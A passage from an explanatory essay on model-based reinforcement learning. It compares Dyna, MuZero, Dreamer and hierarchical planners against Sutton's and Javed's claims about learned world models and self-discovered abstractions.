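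Sutton's own Dyna programs, built in 1990, are a counterexample to his claim that no system learns a model and then plans with it. They learned what each move did in a small maze, then practised simulated moves between real ones. In a later textbook version, an agent without planning needed about 25 trips to find a good route, while an agent that simulated 50 moves for every real one needed about three.

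MuZero, which Silver and colleagues at DeepMind published in full in 2020, is a much larger counterexample. It learned three functions:

1. The first turns what the program sees into an internal state, a list of numbers.
2. The second takes a state and an action, and predicts the next state and the reward.
3. The third takes a state and estimates which actions are promising and how well things will go from there.

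MuZero searched ahead as AlphaZero did, but had to use the second function in place of the rules. It was trained to predict only rewards, good actions and eventual results, so its internal states didn't have to contain a picture of the board. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go. On 57 Atari games, its typical lead over random play was about 20 times a human tester's.

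The model was less general than these scores suggest. *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (He and colleagues, 2023) found that MuZero's model was unreliable at judging ways of playing that differed from the program's own. The search worked largely because it stayed close to moves the program already favoured. MuZero learned each Atari game from 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of play at normal speed, which was possible only because the games are simulations.

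The Dreamer systems, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, need far less experience. Dreamer compresses what it sees into an internal state, learns to predict how that state will change, and practises in imagined sequences of about 15 steps. The third version handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. Dreamer plans beforehand, as Dyna did, by improving its behaviour in imagination, and doesn't search ahead when it acts.

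Dreamer has also worked outside simulation. In *DayDreamer*, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to train a four-legged robot that started on its back. Within an hour of real practice, the robot learned to roll over, stand up and walk. When the researchers began pushing it, it learned within ten minutes to keep its balance or get up again quickly. This is very close to what Javed asked for, a robot that builds its own simulator and corrects it from experience. Unlike Oak Lab's planned agent, though, Dreamer stores old experience and replays it.

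A self-made simulator can also keep an agent from discovering its own mistakes. Sutton and Barto's textbook describes a maze in which a shortcut opens after 3,000 steps. The ordinary Dyna agent never found it. Its model contained a wall there, so every imagined trip confirmed that the long way was best. The remedy was to reward the agent, in its imagination, for trying things it hadn't tried lately:

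imagined reward = predicted reward + κ × √(steps since the last try)

With κ at 0.001, an action the agent hasn't tried for 10,000 steps gets a bonus of 0.1, which may be enough to send it back to the wall. This works in a maze with a few dozen squares. In the real world, an agent will always have far more untried actions than time, so it can't count on finding every error this way. A speaker in a discussion recorded by TalkRL accepted that even much larger models and more reinforcement learning would still leave gaps, because "the world is too big".

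### Abstractions that nobody supplied

Javed claimed more narrowly that no system plans with abstractions it has discovered for itself. He said people don't think by modeling the next second or millisecond. He pointed to elite athletes, who often have odd private terms for very specific things they do, and sometimes no name for them at all. They formed these concepts themselves, through practice, because the concepts were useful.

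Sutton made a similar complaint at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* ("Turing laureate Richard Sutton: AI should evolve on its own like a baby") (胡, 2026) reports that he called it extremely narrow to treat a world model as a low-level physics simulator. He said a model should be able to answer a question such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" and that an agent needs abstraction both in its description of the situation and in time to do so.

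MuZero and Dreamer discover the first kind. No engineer specified what the numbers in MuZero's internal state should represent. But both systems predict one small step at a time, so they lack the second kind, and Javed's claim is strongest on time. A plan of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 predictions from such a model. If each has a 0.1% chance of a serious error, the whole plan has a 37% chance of being right. An agent with a model of actions that each last 100 steps needs only ten predictions. If each prediction of where an action ends is 99% reliable, the plan has a 90% chance of being right.

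Some research has begun to close this gap. Hafner and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, added a manager to a Dreamer-style system. Every eight steps, the manager chooses a goal from internal states that the system has learned to describe compactly, and a second part of the network learns how to reach it. The system guided a simulated ant through mazes that gave a reward only at the end. It discovered its own goals and used a learned model to practise reaching them. But the model still advanced one step at a time, so it couldn't predict the result of pursuing a goal without simulating the steps in between.

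Sutton's own group has made such jumps in very small worlds. In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2023) had programs learn options, the extended actions that OaK relies on, along with models of where each option leads. The programs then used those models to plan in simple grids of rooms. The options that helped most came from subtasks built on features the researchers had supplied. Options found by automatic methods were less useful for planning, but they count against Javed's "no system" claim if it is taken literally. The claim appears to be correct for large systems in complicated worlds.

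Language models handle the same kind of question differently. A model can discuss whether a job will make somebody happy because human writing is full of words like "job" and "happy", and accounts of what happened to people who took a job. The model got those abstractions from us, which is why Javed wouldn't count them. For a task that people have written about, learning from their writing is faster than years of trial and error. It is much less help to a drone that has to navigate by echoes, or to a scientist who needs a concept nobody has thought of yet.
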